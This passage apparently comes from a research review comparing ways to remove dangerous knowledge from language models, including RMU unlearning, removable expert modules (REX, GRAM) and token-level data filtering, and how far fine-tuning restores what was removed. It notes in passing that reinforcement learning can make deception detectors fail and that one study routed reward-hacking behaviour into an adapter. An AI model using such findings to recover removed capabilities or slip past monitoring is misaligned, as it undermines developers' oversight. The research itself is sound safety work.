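Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions restored most of what RMU had appeared to remove, even though the data had been stripped of life-science material. REX held up better, and the accuracy after each step suggests why. In Qwen3.5, accuracy was 62.9 per cent after the deletion and 32.4 after the clean-up. Fine-tuning without the experts returned it to 63.0. The corresponding figures for Intern-S2 were 64.3, 29.6 and 64.6. In these two models, fine-tuning reversed the effect of the clean-up almost exactly but did not restore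 what had been lost by the end of the deletion step. In Gemma 4, it reversed about 60 per cent of the clean-up's effect.

Keeping the experts attached limited the damage. According to the paper, the router kept sending text related to the subject to those experts, so they received most of the updates that would otherwise have restored the knowledge. But only the developer has the experts. Someone who downloads the public model fine-tunes it without them, as in the last row, so that row is the better guide to what happens after release.

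The result is encouraging for structure built in from the start, where deletion produces most of the effect. But the test was limited. The fine-tuning run was short, at 250 million tokens, and the experiment included no reinforcement learning, which can shift activations enough to make deception detectors fail.

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), it eroded the safety behaviour of a 1-billion-parameter model by 25.3 points on average when the last stretch of pretraining was web text, and by 10.5 points when that stretch was safety text. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured behaviour and not where knowledge is stored, but it suggests that the final phase of pretraining affects what lasts. It might therefore be better to keep the anchor penalty on until the end than to switch it off early,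 as Fraser did in the autoencoder.

Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model. The decisive test would be to put one with a few billion parameters through complete post-training, delete a module, and compare the result with a filtered model that had gone through the same post-training.

### Filtering single tokens instead

Building structure into a model has to compete with better data filters as well as with unlearning. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. To label tokens, they took a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing language model and picked out about 600 of its dictionary entries that concern medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these entries, or if it activated one and was next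 to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

They tried two ways of using the result. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. Both methods preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge, because a document filter discards harmless sentences along with the medical ones.

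With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure is less certain because it appears to come from extending the fitted line below the smallest model. If every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Test questions give firmer evidence, with the filtered models scoring near chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and they showed no visible loss in other subjects.

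The removal also resisted fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, bringing a model back to the unfiltered level on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. For all these methods, however, the compute needed for this fine-tuning was smaller relative to pretraining compute in larger models. This trend is the opposite of the one Anthropic describes for GRAM, and it comes from directly measuring the effort needed for full recovery.

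GRAM has matched a loose filter, and none of these papers compares a removable module with a strict one. Roland and colleagues filtered only papers from chosen archives and left web pages on the same subjects in the training data, whereas Rathi and Radford searched every page. On Roland and colleagues' scale, the factor of 7,000 is a compute ratio of 0.00014, while GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was about 0.7 at 200 million parameters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because medicine takes up much more of the educational web than nuclear physics does.

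Token filtering is therefore the better choice, on current evidence, for a developer who has a good classifier and will release a single model. It needs no change to the network, and it has passed tests that ask the model questions as well as tests that measure loss. It also made refusals easier to train. After refusal training, models with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.

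Built-in structure has an advantage over filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the missing material back into a private copy of a filtered model. This would be practical for one or two versions, but with many subjects and many kinds of user, a set of modules that combine freely would be much easier to manage. Filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two branches of the removed subject, so a developer could not easily apply different rules to each.

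Structure also has the advantage when labels are badly incomplete, as in the half-labelled test, or when nobody knows during training which document someone will ask to remove. The same is true for traits, although Rathi and Radford expect filtering to help there too, for example by leaving out text about how developers test and monitor models. They haven't tried it.

Loss masking and gradient routing can use the same token labels. Loss masking stops the model from learning from a flagged token, while gradient routing lets a reserved part of the network learn from it. A developer could use Rathi and Radford's classifier to send flagged tokens to a removable module, which might combine their precise labels with a full version of the model for vetted users. Cloud and colleagues routed single tokens in 2024, but chose them from a list of 20 words. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might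 avoid filtering by teaching a model to "organize itself by capability" during pretraining.

### Trials in frontier models

Most leading developers already use some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. No developer has reported training a frontier model with any of the structures in the table. The largest tests so far are REX, at 35 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model in which Ward and colleagues routed cheating into an adapter. Both started from models that were already trained. Steerling-8B is the largest model trained with structure from the start.

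In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski ask frontier laboratories to pilot anchoring, which they expect to fit into existing training as an extra penalty. There are no results yet from suppressing an anchored concept in even a small transformer, so laboratories have little reason to agree. GRAM is closer to being ready. A developer could give a production model one module for a harmless niche subject, as Roland and colleagues did with the programming language Lisp, and delete it after post-training. Such a trial would involve no dangerous knowledge, and would measure the method's downsides at full size and show whether the separation lasts.
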